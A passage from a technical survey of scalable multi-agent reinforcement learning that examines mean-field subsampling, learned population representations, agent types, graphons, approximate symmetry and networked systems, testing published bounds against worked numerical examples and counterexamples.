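1. The global agent draws $k$ local agents at random, observes their states and takes the action that the small team's policy gives the global agent.
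2. Each local agent draws $k-1$ others, treats itself and them as the small team, and takes its own part of the resulting joint action.
3. At the next step, everyone draws a fresh sample.

Anand and colleagues put the sample complexity at order $k^d$, compared with order $N^d$ for full counting. Both also have a factor for the global agent's states and actions, and the algorithm uses a joint table of order $d^k$ when that bound is smaller. Take 1,000 agents with five states and two actions each, so $d = 10$, and let $k = 7$, roughly the natural logarithm of 1,000. The bound then falls from $10^{30}$ to about 282 million, and the exact number of count vectors falls from about 3 × 10²¹ to 11,440. The algorithm would still use the joint table, which has 10 million combinations, because it compares that number with the loose bound of 282 million instead of the exact 11,440.

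The saving is in storage and computation more than in samples. If the global agent has five states and two actions, the whole system has only 60 unknown transition distributions, 10 for the global agent and 50 for a local one. A learner could estimate these directly and plan with them, and the number of samples needed would grow only as a fixed power of $k$. Anand and colleagues instead use a lemma that requires a number of random draws per update that grows like $k^{d+3.5}$. That is about $10^{20}$ draws in this example, a figure that is due more to the proof than to the difficulty of the problem.

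### How large the sample must be

For rewards between 0 and 1, the main theorem bounds the loss in discounted reward, compared with the best centralised policy, by

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{N-k+1}{2Nk}\,\ln\frac{40\,|S||A||A_g|\,k^{|A|+1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}} \;+\; \frac{4}{\sqrt k},$$

where $|A_g|$ is the number of global actions. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - 1/(100e^k)$. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, up to a logarithmic factor, and barely depends on $N$ once the population is much larger than the sample.

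With $\gamma = 0.9$, two global actions and $k = 7$, the leading term is

$$100\,\sqrt{0.071 \times 16.15} \approx 107.$$

The largest possible discounted reward is 10, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this sample size. The next table covers larger samples.

| Sampled agents $k$, out of 1,000 | Count vectors | Leading term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11,440 | 107 |
| 28 | 124 million | 58 |
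| 100 | about 4 trillion | 32 |
| 577 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 996 | about 3 × 10²¹ | 0.8 |

The bound first drops below 10, the maximum loss, when the sample includes nearly 600 of the 1,000 agents, and at that size the table is far too large to store. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 takes 996 agents. In a very large population, the two thresholds are about 1,500 and more than 200,000 agents.

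Anand and colleagues emphasise the choice $k = O(\log N)$, which makes the running time polylogarithmic in $N$, exponentially faster than counting every agent. The error still tends to zero, but only like $1/\sqrt{\log N}$, so halving it from its level at a thousand agents takes a population of $10^{12}$.

A sample of seven may still work well in practice, since the bound covers the worst case. If the dispatcher's best action depends only on whether most robots are in one zone, and 80 percent of them are, most of the sample will also be in that zone about 97 percent of the time.

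### When agents draw different samples

The proof relies on agents not reacting directly to the crowd. This makes $L_P$ zero, so inherited errors never grow and the theorem needs no cap on the discount factor. If two teams' distributions over state-action pairs differ by $\delta$ in total, their Q-values differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The proof then bounds how far a random sample strays from the population and adds up the resulting losses over time, which contributes the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

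As printed, the first step of the argument is too strong. It implies that a team of one and a team of a thousand have the same value whenever their distributions coincide. But a dispatcher with one robot can respond to that robot's random moves, while a dispatcher with a thousand has to compromise between them. Adding the sampling error of each later time step should repair the argument and keep the $1/\sqrt k$ rate, but the bound would gain at least one more factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

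A more serious problem arises when local agents draw separate samples. In one example, agents start on the left or the right and choose once where to settle. An agent that settles on the side where it started earns a bonus of 0.01. From the next step on, an agent earns 1 whenever the global agent serves the local agent's chosen side, and the global agent can serve only one side at a time. The example fits the model because each local agent's reward depends only on its own state and action and the global state. The best plan is for everyone to settle on the side where the majority started.

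Suppose exactly half of the agents start on each side and $k$ is odd. About half of the samples then have a majority on the left, and the rest have one on the right. Each agent follows the majority in its own sample, so the population ends up split and earns about 1/2 per step instead of 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the loss is about 4.5 out of a possible 9. Larger samples do not help as long as the agents draw them separately. But for samples of 100,000 from a population of a billion, the theorem's bound on the loss is below 1.5, so the theorem cannot hold as stated.

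If all agents use the same sample, they agree on the majority and the loss almost disappears. This case matches the key comparison in the proof, which evaluates a joint action computed from one sample. Anand and colleagues also describe variants in which agents share their randomness. But sharing requires a broadcast to the whole population, which loses some of the appeal of letting each agent look at a few others.

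### Two small experiments

The experiments test SUBSAMPLE-MFQ on two tasks, with 20 random draws per update. In the first, eight local agents and a global agent move on a six-by-six grid. The global agent is rewarded for moving up and down, and the local agents for moving from side to side around it. Anand and colleagues report that reward rises steadily with the sample size $k$ and that samples smaller than the full team lose only a little reward. Movement on this grid is deterministic, and the task description has all agents start in the same place. If the simulations also started them together, local agents following one deterministic rule would stay together, and a sample of one would describe them all exactly.

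The second task adapts the Gaussian squeeze, in which controllers send vehicles onto a shared road and should send neither too many nor too few in total. The original reward depends on the sum of all actions, so it does not fit the additive model. In the adapted version, each local agent has a state from 1 to 4 and an action from 0 to 4, and the global state is the average local state, rounded up. Defining the global state this way breaks the assumption that local agents do not affect $P_g$.

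The adapted rules also remove the need to coordinate. A local agent's action has no effect on its next state and enters its reward only through the term $-\max(s_i, a_i)$. Choosing 0 is therefore optimal whatever the others do, and the global agent has only one action. Anand and colleagues report that computing time grows steeply with $k$ for eight agents, which confirms that a smaller $k$ saves computation. They also report that reward rises with $k$ for 50 agents. A likely cause is estimation error from the 20 draws. Better knowledge of the other agents cannot explain the rise, because the optimal action does not depend on what they do.

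### When local agents see only themselves

SUBSAMPLE-MFQ requires every local agent to observe $k-1$ others at each step. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, keep the same model but allow much less communication. The global agent sees $k$ local agents, and each local agent sees only its own state and the global state. For example, a server that trains a model across many phones can query only a few phones per round and then broadcasts an update to all of them.

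ALTERNATING-MARL alternates between improving the global agent's policy and the local agents' rule. While the local rule is fixed, the global agent learns a best response to it on a team of $k$ local agents. Local actions then follow from local states, so the table only needs counts over states. For $k = 7$ and five states, there are 330 possible counts, compared with 11,440 over state-action pairs.

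With the global rule fixed, the local agents learn a shared rule. This half is harder because the next global state depends on agents that a local agent cannot see. The algorithm simulates $k$ copies of a local agent that move one after another within each time step, which turns the problem into an ordinary, though larger, Markov decision process. A standard solver would normally return a rule that uses the states of all $k$ copies, but a real local agent sees only one. Anand and Karmarkar state that a near-optimal rule for the original problem can be recovered from the larger one. The guarantee depends on this recovery, and best responses under limited observation are often hard to compute.

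The algorithm accepts a new rule only if it raises the estimated team reward by more than a set margin, and it stops when a proposal makes no clear difference. Since the discounted reward has an upper limit, the algorithm can accept only a limited number of changes. Treating the shared local rule as one player also turns an $(N+1)$-player game into a two-player game. Best responses can take exponentially many rounds to settle when agents update separately.

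The theorem guarantees an approximate Nash equilibrium in which neither side can gain more than order $1/\sqrt k$, up to logarithmic factors, by changing its rule alone. This is weaker than near-optimality, even though all agents share the same reward. In the three-action penalty game, both agents choosing action 2 is an equilibrium that gives a reward of 4, while another pair of actions gives 10. Anand and Karmarkar settle for an equilibrium because the best centralised policy would need information that no agent has, and because alternating updates can get stuck where only a simultaneous change would help.

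In the earlier example, with $k = 7$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound on the possible gain is about 970, again out of a maximum of 10. It drops below 10 only when $k$ reaches about 80,000. The number of samples is of order $k^{2|S|+4.5}$, with the number of local actions as a factor rather than part of the exponent. For the warehouse robots, with four states and five actions, the exponent is 12.5, compared with $d = 20$ for SUBSAMPLE-MFQ. For five states and two actions, it is 14.5 rather than 10, so the new method has the smaller exponent when agents have many actions.

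### Keeping only the averages that matter

Sampling shortens the list of agents but still counts them at every state-action pair. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, shorten the list of pairs instead. They study mean-field games in which the crowd may affect everyone directly, but only through a few numbers. Let $\nu_t(s,a)$ be the share of the population at each pair at time $t$, and let $f_t(s,a)$ be a vector of $p$ features. The representation is the average feature vector,

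$$z_t = \sum_{s,a} \nu_t(s,a)\, f_t(s,a),$$

and rewards and transition probabilities may depend on $\nu_t$ only through $z_t$. With one indicator feature per pair, $z_t$ is the full distribution and $p = d$. The aim is to find a much smaller $p$, without knowing the features in advance.

Their example is a routing game with five origins, five destinations and two layers of four intermediate nodes. A traveller's state is an origin and destination, which gives 25 states. An action picks one node in each layer, which gives 16 actions and $d = 400$. Every route consists of three road segments, and the network has $20 + 16 + 20 = 56$ segments. Delays depend only on the load of each segment, meaning the share of travellers who use it, so 56 numbers replace 400. (Only 47 of them can vary freely, because the traffic that enters a node must also leave it and the total is fixed.)

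The feature vector of a state-action pair has a 1 for each segment on its route and 0 elsewhere. Averaging over the population then gives the loads. The delay on segment $e$ with load $z_e$ is

$$\tau_e + \alpha_e \frac{z_e}{c_e} + \beta_e \Big(\frac{z_e}{c_e}\Big)^2,$$

where $\tau_e$ is the delay on an empty road, $c_e$ is the capacity, and $\alpha_e$ and $\beta_e$ set how strongly congestion slows traffic. A traveller's reward falls with the total delay along the route.

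In games with several steps, $z_t$ alone is not enough to evaluate an action. Makkar and colleagues prove this with a two-step game. At the first step, agents choose between places A and B, and the crowd affects neither rewards nor movements, so $z_0$ is the same whatever they choose. At the second step, an agent in A earns a reward equal to the share of agents there. Choosing A is therefore worth 1 if everyone else chooses it and 0 if nobody else does, a difference that appears only in $z_1$.

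A planner therefore cannot treat $z_t$ as the state of a smaller decision process. Makkar and colleagues instead evaluate policies along the whole path $z_0, \dots, z_{H-1}$. Computing this path still requires updating the full distribution at each step, but that is a simple calculation even with 400 shares. The hard part is learning how rewards and transitions vary over a 399-dimensional space, and the representation makes that unnecessary.

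### Learning the averages from logged data

Makkar and colleagues assume that the learner cannot run new experiments and must learn from $n$ logged episodes, each generated by some population policy. An episode contains one agent's trajectory and, at every step, the states and actions of $M$ other agents. They also assume that the learner has a finite list $\Theta$ of candidate models that includes the true one. Each model consists of features, rewards and transition probabilities.

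For each candidate model, the algorithm averages its features over the snapshots and checks how well the model predicts the logged rewards and transitions. It keeps every model that fits nearly as well as the best. It then scores each population policy by the highest reward any remaining model predicts for a deviating agent, minus the lowest reward any of them predicts for a conforming agent. This score is an upper bound on exploitability as long as the true model is among those kept. The algorithm returns the policy with the lowest score.

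With the model constants held fixed, the exploitability of the result is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\kappa}\,\left(\sqrt{\frac{H^3\log(|\Theta|/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{H^3}{M}}\right).$$

More episodes reduce the first term but not the second. The second term comes from the snapshots, which give the learner a noisy version of $z_t$, and halving this term takes four times as many agents per snapshot.

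A small representation helps here. With $M = 1{,}024$, the typical error in any one segment's load is at most 0.016. The full histogram of 400 shares has a total absolute error of about 0.5, out of a possible 2, when travellers are spread evenly. Most of that error is irrelevant because it concerns differences between crowds that produce the same loads.

The coefficient $\kappa$ measures whether the logs are informative enough for the learner to evaluate some policy close to an equilibrium and at least one good response to it. This requires less than covering every possible deviation, but nobody can compute $\kappa$ beforehand because it depends on an equilibrium the learner has not found yet. If the logs come from drivers who never used the northern roads, they may contain no information about an equilibrium that relies on those roads, and $\kappa$ can be infinite.

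The number of states does not appear explicitly in the bound, but it can affect the constants. A richer system usually needs a longer list $\Theta$. The theorem also assumes that every possible transition has some minimum probability, and the snapshot term grows as this minimum shrinks. If an action can lead to 1,000 different states, the minimum is at most 0.001. The set of possible transitions also must not depend on the crowd, which rules out a road that becomes completely impassable above a certain load.

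### The routing experiment

The full algorithm is too slow to run, as Makkar and colleagues acknowledge, because it searches over all policies and all remaining models. Their experiment therefore tests only the idea of learning a representation. The routing game has one step, so there are no transitions to learn. Neural networks predict a traveller's reward from the route and a snapshot of the population. A solver then looks for an equilibrium of the game with the predicted rewards, and Makkar and colleagues measure the resulting policy's exploitability under the true rewards. Given the true rewards, the solver reaches an exploitability of about 0.00001, so it adds little error.

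The six reward models differ in what they receive about the crowd:

| Model | Information about the population |
|---|---|
| Single agent | None |
| Raw mean | Average of the travellers' origins, destinations and actions, coded separately |
| Learned representation | Average of features that the network learns for each traveller |
| Full histogram | Share of the snapshot at each of the 400 pairs |
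| Loads from snapshot | The true features, averaged over the snapshot |
| Exact loads | The true loads, without sampling noise |

The raw mean loses information about which origins and nodes go together. Suppose half of the travellers start at origin 1 and half at origin 2, and half use node 1 and half node 2. The raw mean is the same whether the travellers from origin 1 all use node 1 or all use node 2, but the loads on the roads out of origin 1 differ. The learned representation avoids this loss by encoding each traveller's whole route before averaging.

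Makkar and colleagues varied the number of logged observations from 1,000 to 200,000 and the snapshot size from 1 to 1,024, with five training runs each. With the most observations and the largest snapshots, the two models with the true features did best, with nearly equal results. The learned representation came next, followed by the raw mean and then the single-agent model. The order was the same for reward prediction and exploitability. As expected, the learned representation had no advantage over the raw mean with snapshots of one traveller, because there was nothing to average.

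The full histogram did worse on average than the learned representation, although it contains everything needed to calculate the loads. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because keeping the total number of weights equal left the histogram network with hidden layers of only 20 units, while the learned encoder had 64. Twenty units cannot represent 47 independent loads, so the histogram network could not have represented the rewards exactly however much data it had. A single linear layer with 22,400 weights would compute all 56 loads from the histogram, but the weight limit left about 9,600 for this part of the network. Makkar and colleagues note that a different architecture or more training could change the result. The experiment does show that a shared encoder uses a limited number of weights well, much as the permutation-invariant critic did for Li and colleagues.

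The setup also made the encoder easier to learn, because its output had exactly 56 numbers, the true number of segments, and its input already separated origin, destination and action. A designer who doesn't know the right size would have to choose it by testing predictions on held-out data. Equilibria are also relatively easy to find in this game because delays rise with congestion. Games without such structure can be computationally hard, and a good representation would not change that.

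### What each approach must assume

| | SUBSAMPLE-MFQ | ALTERNATING-MARL | Learned representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Cooperative control | Cooperative, but aims for an equilibrium | Mean-field game |
| How the crowd may matter | Only through the global agent's choices | Only through the global agent's choices | Directly, through $p$ averages |
| Data | Simulator | Simulator | Logs with population snapshots |
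| What a local agent observes when acting | Itself, the global state and $k-1$ others | Itself and the global state | Itself and the time |
| Main source of cost | $k^d$ or $d^k$ | $k^{2\lvert S\rvert+4.5}$ or $\lvert S\rvert^k$ | Search over models and policies |
| Assumption hardest to check | No direct crowding, and a shared sample | Local best responses from local information | True model on the list, informative logs |

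SUBSAMPLE-MFQ cannot handle the routing game, because one traveller's delay depends directly on the others. The learned representation can, but it works only when the crowd's influence passes through a few averages. If the reward depended separately on each of the 400 shares, $p$ would be 400 and the summary would be no smaller. Both approaches also treat agents with the same state as interchangeable. Anand and colleagues suggest graphons, functions that describe how strongly different pairs of agents interact, as one way to relax this assumption.

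A designer can test part of each assumption. For SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, they can hold the global state fixed, add robots to a zone and see whether the other robots slow down. For a learned representation, they can find two crowds with the same loads but different histograms and compare the rewards on the same route. These tests can refute an assumption but not prove it, as with swapping two agents to test whether they are interchangeable.

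## Agents that differ: types, networks and approximate symmetry

The vehicles in a ride-hailing fleet of cars and vans are not interchangeable, because a van carries more passengers and earns a different profit. The simplest solution is to include each vehicle's type in its state, just as the state of each parcel-carrying robot includes its destination.

### Types as part of the state

With $K$ types, the number of state-action pairs rises from $d$ to $Kd$. An agent's type never changes, however, so we can count each type separately. If there are $N_k$ agents of type $k$, the number of count vectors is

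$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \binom{N_k+d-1}{d-1}.$$

When the types are equally large, this grows like $N^{K(d-1)}$, so the exponent is proportional to the number of types. The table shows the effect for 100 agents with $d = 4$.

| Types | Agents per type | Count vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 176,851 |
| 2 | 50 | about 549 million |
| 4 | 25 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 10 | about 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 1 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

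With 100 types we are back at the joint table.

Treating each type as infinitely large removes the counts but adds an approximation error. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, bound this error for cooperative agents. If a type influences the others in proportion to its share of the whole population, the error is of order

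$$\big(\sqrt{|S|}+\sqrt{|A|}\big)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sqrt{N_k},$$

which is proportional to $\sqrt{K/N}$ for equally large types. If agents respond to the distribution within each type separately, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sqrt{N_k}$ becomes $\sum_k 1/\sqrt{N_k}$.

Suppose a fleet of 10,000 vehicles includes 100 vans. The first sum is 0.011, only slightly above the 0.01 for a uniform fleet. The second is 0.11, because the share of vans that are free fluctuates as much as it would in a fleet of only 100. A rare type therefore does little harm to the approximation if it matters only through its small share of the traffic, but it does more if riders wait specifically for vans.

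In the second case, the cap on the discount factor also falls as the number of types grows. With $L_P = L_Q = 0.1$, the theorem requires $\gamma$ to be below 0.76 for one type, 0.42 for four and 0.2 for ten. In the first case, the cap does not depend on $K$.

Mondal and colleagues also give a policy-gradient algorithm whose error is of the same order as the approximation error $e$, using about $e^{-3}$ samples. It trains a parameterised policy instead of filling a table and follows one representative agent per type. The representatives choose their actions independently given their states, which keeps the computation from growing exponentially with $K$.

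### A mean action for each type

Types can also refine MF-Q, the mean-action method from 2018. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent's Q-function a separate mean action for every type of neighbour.

A small game shows why this can help. An agent with four neighbours chooses up or down. It earns 2 for matching its left and upper neighbours and loses 2 for matching its right and lower ones. The agent should choose up when the first pair chooses up and the second chooses down, and it should choose down when the pairs swap. Half of the neighbours choose up in both situations, so MF-Q has to use the same table entries for both. If the situations are equally common, each action earns 0 on average. With a separate mean action for each pair, the agent can learn to earn 2 every time.

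Subramanian and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of the average distance between an agent's action and the mean action of its type. If half of the neighbours always attack and the others always retreat, this distance is about 0.71 with one type and zero if each half is its own type. But splitting 100 neighbours with five actions into four groups of 25 raises the number of possible inputs from 4.6 million to about 3 × 10¹⁷, so a learner sees each one much less often. This counts against their conclusion that extra types carry no risk of overfitting and only add computation.

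When the types are unknown, the algorithm groups agents by their recent actions using K-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data points into $K$ groups. The resulting groups reflect differences in behaviour, which do not always match differences in how agents affect others. In the four-neighbour game, for example, all the neighbours choose at random, so the algorithm cannot tell the two pairs apart by their actions.

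In a battle between four teams of 72 agents, the multi-type method won 60 percent of 1,000 games against MF-Q, its actor-critic variant MF-AC and independent learners. Each algorithm kept the same team throughout, and the teams had different rewards. The multi-type team got its largest reward for killing agents trained with MF-AC, which had done worst in training, so the team assignment may have helped it win. In a predator-prey game with unknown types, the algorithms changed teams every 200 games. The multi-type method still won most often, but by a smaller margin.

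### Weighted averages and graphons

Influence can also vary from pair to pair, as nearby cars slow a driver down more than cars across town do. Let $W(i,j)$ be the weight of agent $j$ in the average that agent $i$ responds to, with each agent's weights adding up to 1. Agent $i$ then responds to

$$\mu_i(s) = \sum_j W(i,j)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_j = s\},$$

where the indicator is 1 if agent $j$ is in state $s$ and 0 otherwise.

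Sometimes the weights cancel out. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, assume that the weights each agent *receives* from others also add up to 1, and that rewards are linear in $\mu_i$ apart from a term for the agent's own state and action. Averaging over the population gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \Big(\sum_i W(i,j)\Big)\mathbf{1}\{s_j = s\} = \mu(s),$$

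so the team's average reward depends only on the ordinary distribution. They conclude that an ordinary mean-field model has the usual error of order $1/\sqrt N$.

Linear rewards do not guarantee the bound, however, if transition probabilities depend nonlinearly on the weighted share of agents in each state. Suppose that agents come in pairs and each responds only to its partner. An agent moves to state 1 with probability $x^2$, where $x$ is the share it sees in state 1, and otherwise moves to state 0. With a single partner, $x$ is 0 or 1, so each agent copies its partner's state. If half of the agents are in state 1, half will be there at the next step. The ordinary mean-field model uses $x = 1/2$ for every agent and predicts 25 percent, however many pairs there are. This rule is Lipschitz continuous, as Mondal and colleagues assume transitions to be, so the bound cannot hold for arbitrary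 weights without a further condition.

A graphon keeps the uneven weights in the limit. It is a symmetric function $W(x,y)$ that gives the strength of interaction, from 0 to 1, between any two positions $x$ and $y$ in a large network. Positions are usually numbers between 0 and 1. Mathematicians derive graphons as limits of ever larger dense networks, in which a typical agent interacts with a sizeable fraction of all the others. If agent $i$ has position $x_i$, it responds to

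$$g_i(s) = \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} W(x_i,x_j)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_j = s\}}{\sum_{j\neq i} W(x_i,x_j)}.$$

A constant graphon gives every agent practically the same average, and a graphon made of constant blocks reproduces a set of types. For robots spaced evenly along an aisle, the graphon might be $e^{-10|x-y|}$, which falls with distance. Suppose all robots in the first half of the aisle are working and the rest are idle. The ordinary average is 50 percent working for every robot, but the weighted average is above 99 percent for a robot at the working end and below 1 percent for a robot at the idle end.

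In the limit, each position has its own distribution, so a computer has to divide the positions into bins. Agents in the same bin are effectively one type, and using 20 bins multiplies the exponent of the count by 20.

The designer also has to know the graphon. *Learning Regularized Graphon Mean-Field Games with Unknown Graphons* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) estimates it from sampled agents, whether or not their positions are known. Given good estimates, the paper's learning algorithm approaches an equilibrium of a regularised game at a rate of $T^{-1/3}$ after $T$ iterations, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eight times as many iterations.

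### Sampling neighbours by their influence

In *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) avoid the bins with an algorithm called GMFS. Each agent draws $k$ others with probabilities proportional to their weights, rather than with equal probability as in SUBSAMPLE-MFQ. A plain average over this sample is an unbiased estimate of $g_i$. The model also lets neighbours affect an agent's rewards and movements directly, so unlike SUBSAMPLE-MFQ's, it allows for congestion.

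All agents share a Q-function of their own state, their own action and the sampled histogram. GMFS learns it from a simulator for a team of $k+1$ agents, with a number of samples of order $k^d$ up to other factors. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and rewards and transitions that are Lipschitz continuous in $g_i$. It bounds the loss by order

$$\frac{L_P}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{k}},$$

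up to logarithmic factors. With three states, three actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $L_P = 1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the full bound for $k = 24$ is about 750, while no policy can earn more than 20. It drops below 20 only when each agent samples about 52,000 others.

The absence of a cap on $\gamma$ is surprising, since crowds can amplify errors in this model. The proof relies on the claim that if two neighbourhood distributions differ by a share $\delta$ of the agents, the Q-values differ by at most $4L_P\delta/(1-\gamma)$. This fails in an example where everyone's weights are equal and agents earn $x$, the share on the left, and go left with probability $\tfrac12 + 4(x-\tfrac12)$, cut off at 0 and 1. If $x$ starts at exactly one half, agents earn 0.5 per step on average. If it starts one millionth higher in a large enough population, everyone is on the left after about ten steps. At $\gamma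 = 0.9$ the two values differ by about 1.9, but the claimed bound is only 0.00016. The proof therefore needs a limit on feedback like those in the other cooperative theorems.

The experiment has 25 robots on a five-by-five grid, each idle, in transit or working. Working is the most valuable state, but rewards fall when neighbours within a radius of 0.3 are also working. Over 30 runs for each sample size $k$, the average return rose with $k$ and was close to its best level from about $k = 8$.

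This is a weak test of sampling, because if the grid spans the unit square, at most eight robots lie within the radius, and a robot could look at all of them. Eight neighbours in three states have 45 possible counts, compared with 325 for a sample of 24. The congestion penalty also reaches its maximum once 12 percent of the neighbours are working, so it depends only on whether *any* neighbour is working. If one of eight neighbours is working, a sample of eight drawn with replacement misses it 34 percent of the time, and a sample of 24 misses it 4 percent of the time. This probably explains part of the improvement with $k$.

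### Replacing an uneven game with a symmetric one

Instead of modelling the differences between agents, a designer can average them out and bound the damage. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this for any game with $N$ players who share the same sets of states and actions:

1. For each player, average the reward over every way of reassigning the other players' states and actions among them. The result depends only on how many of the others are at each state-action pair.
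2. Average these functions over all players, so that everyone has the same reward. Treat the transition probabilities in the same way.
3. Extend both functions to distributions that $N$ players cannot produce, without making them any steeper.

This gives an ordinary mean-field game. The constant $\beta$ is the largest difference between a player's true reward and the averaged one in the same situation, and $\alpha$ is the corresponding difference for transition probabilities. Both are zero if the players are interchangeable. If everyone follows an equilibrium of the averaged game, exploitability in the real game is at most of order

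$$H^2\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\alpha\right) + \beta H,$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the population update and $H$ is the number of steps. The last term is easy to derive. Averaging changes a player's total reward by at most $\beta H$, both for conforming and for deviating, so the gain from deviating changes by at most $2\beta H$. Errors in the transitions can grow from step to step, as sampling errors do. Adding players reduces only the $1/\sqrt N$ term.

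In the two-road game, suppose drivers dislike congestion to different degrees, so that driver $i$ loses $c_i$ times the share of drivers on the chosen road. Each $c_i$ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and the average is 1, so $\beta = 0.1$. In the averaged game, drivers again take the first road with probability 0.6. In a large population, the most sensitive drivers could gain 0.012 by always taking the second road, and the least sensitive could gain 0.008 by always taking the first. The bound $2\beta H$ is 0.2.

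The method also needs a game without dominant players. If one player's move can change another's reward by 0.1, the theorem's bound on the averaged reward's Lipschitz constant is at least 100 for 1,000 players. The bound stays constant as the number of players $N$ grows only if each player's influence shrinks like $1/N$.

During learning, all players follow the same policy. The algorithm estimates that policy's Q-values from one player's experience in the real game, improves the policy, and repeats. If the averaged game has monotone rewards and its transitions do not depend on the population, Yardim and He prove a bound that does not include $N$ and is of order $\epsilon^{-6}$ trajectories ($\epsilon^{-4}$ rounds of $\epsilon^{-2}$ trajectories each).

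But $\epsilon$ is not the final exploitability. The algorithm uses regularisation with weight $\tau$, and the theorem bounds exploitability by order

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\epsilon + \alpha + \beta + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right) + \tau.$$

To reach an exploitability of $\eta$ in a symmetric game, $\tau$ must be of order $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ of order $\eta^2$. This requires on the order of $\eta^{-12}$ trajectories, the same exponent as in Hu and Zhang's result for merely monotone rewards. Regularisation also magnifies the effect of unevenness. With $\beta = 0.1$ and unlimited data and players, the bound on exploitability is still about 0.63 at the best choice of $\tau$, ignoring constants.

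The experimental results are much better than the bounds guarantee. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 2,000 agents and $\beta \approx 0.1$, and in an epidemic game with 1,000 agents and $\alpha \approx \beta \approx 0.1$, the shared policy quickly reached low exploitability. Separate policies for each agent had trouble converging and took longer to train. In a taxi game with more than a billion states per agent, a shared neural network also earned more reward than networks that received each agent's identity as an input. The theorem cannot explain the epidemic result, because that game has 20 steps and $\alpha H^2$ alone is therefore about 40, about twice the largest possible reward.

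### Sparse networks

In a road network, a jam at the next junction matters far more than the average traffic in the city. Methods for sparse networks keep each agent's identity and ignore agents that are far away. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) bases its algorithm on the time influence takes to travel through the network.

Suppose that an agent's next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its direct neighbours, and that its policy uses only its own state. A change five hops away then needs five steps to reach the agent. If two joint state-action pairs agree on everyone within $\ell$ hops of agent $i$, its expected rewards are the same up to step $\ell$. For rewards between 0 and 1, it follows that

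$$|Q_i(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{a}) - Q_i(\mathbf{s}',\mathbf{a}')| \le \frac{\gamma^{\ell+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A Q-function that depends only on agents within $\ell$ hops is therefore nearly exact if $\ell$ is large. Influence may also fade faster, by a factor $\rho < \gamma$ per hop, for instance because agents' states soon stop depending on their past. The algorithm finds a policy within order $\rho^{\ell+1}$ of a stationary point, meaning a policy that no small change clearly improves but that need not be the best one.

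The next table shows what it takes to reduce $\rho^{\ell+1}$ to 1 percent when $d = 4$.

| Fading factor $\rho$ | Hops $\ell$ | Agents on a line | Table entries | Agents on a square grid | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43 | 87 | about 2 × 10⁵² | 3,785 | about 10²²⁷⁹ |
| 0.5 | 6 | 13 | 67 million | 85 | about 10⁵¹ |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 64 | 5 | 1,024 |

The total number of agents does not matter, but discounting alone is far too weak to keep the neighbourhood small when $\gamma = 0.9$. The same difficulty arises in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026). If policies also use the states of direct neighbours, the paper's general argument guarantees only $\rho = \sqrt\gamma$, or about 0.95. Some of its results require $\rho(d-1) < 1$, where $d$ is the maximum number of neighbours. A line ($d =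 2$) meets this condition, but a square grid ($d = 4$) needs $\rho$ below 1/3, which the paper has to assume.

Without discounting, agents' influence on one another does not automatically fade with distance. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) notes that the problem is intractable in the worst case, and proves that influence fades under a condition that makes disturbances die out with distance. In its numerical tests, fading occurred in many randomly generated systems.

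### Dense networks with dominant agents

Truncating a dense network saves little computation, because almost every agent is within one or two hops of every other. Averaging works poorly in a sparse network. If an agent has four neighbours, the share of them taking a given action changes in steps of 25 percentage points, and adding agents elsewhere does not make it smoother. A designer can therefore use truncation when agents have few neighbours and influence fades quickly with distance, and averaging when each agent responds to many others that each have a small effect.

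Some systems meet neither condition. An example would be a payment network of 1,000 banks in which 50 large banks each have different rules and trade heavily with every other bank. Giving each large bank its own type adds 50 types with one member each, so their behaviour does not average out. With $d = 4$, the large banks alone have $4^{50}$, or about 10³⁰, joint state-action pairs. A graphon does not help, because its approximation relies on many agents near each position. In the symmetrised game, $\beta$ would be large and the condition on dominant players would fail. Truncation would keep every bank, because they are all one hop from the large ones.

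A single dominant agent, like the dispatcher in SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, is manageable, but each additional one multiplies the size of the table by $d$. Carmona and Laurière suggest research on combining local information about the network with averages over larger groups. This could help model a bank with a few important partners and many minor ones, but 50 large banks that all affect each other would still need a joint model.

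## Experiments: simulated games, traffic and taxi data

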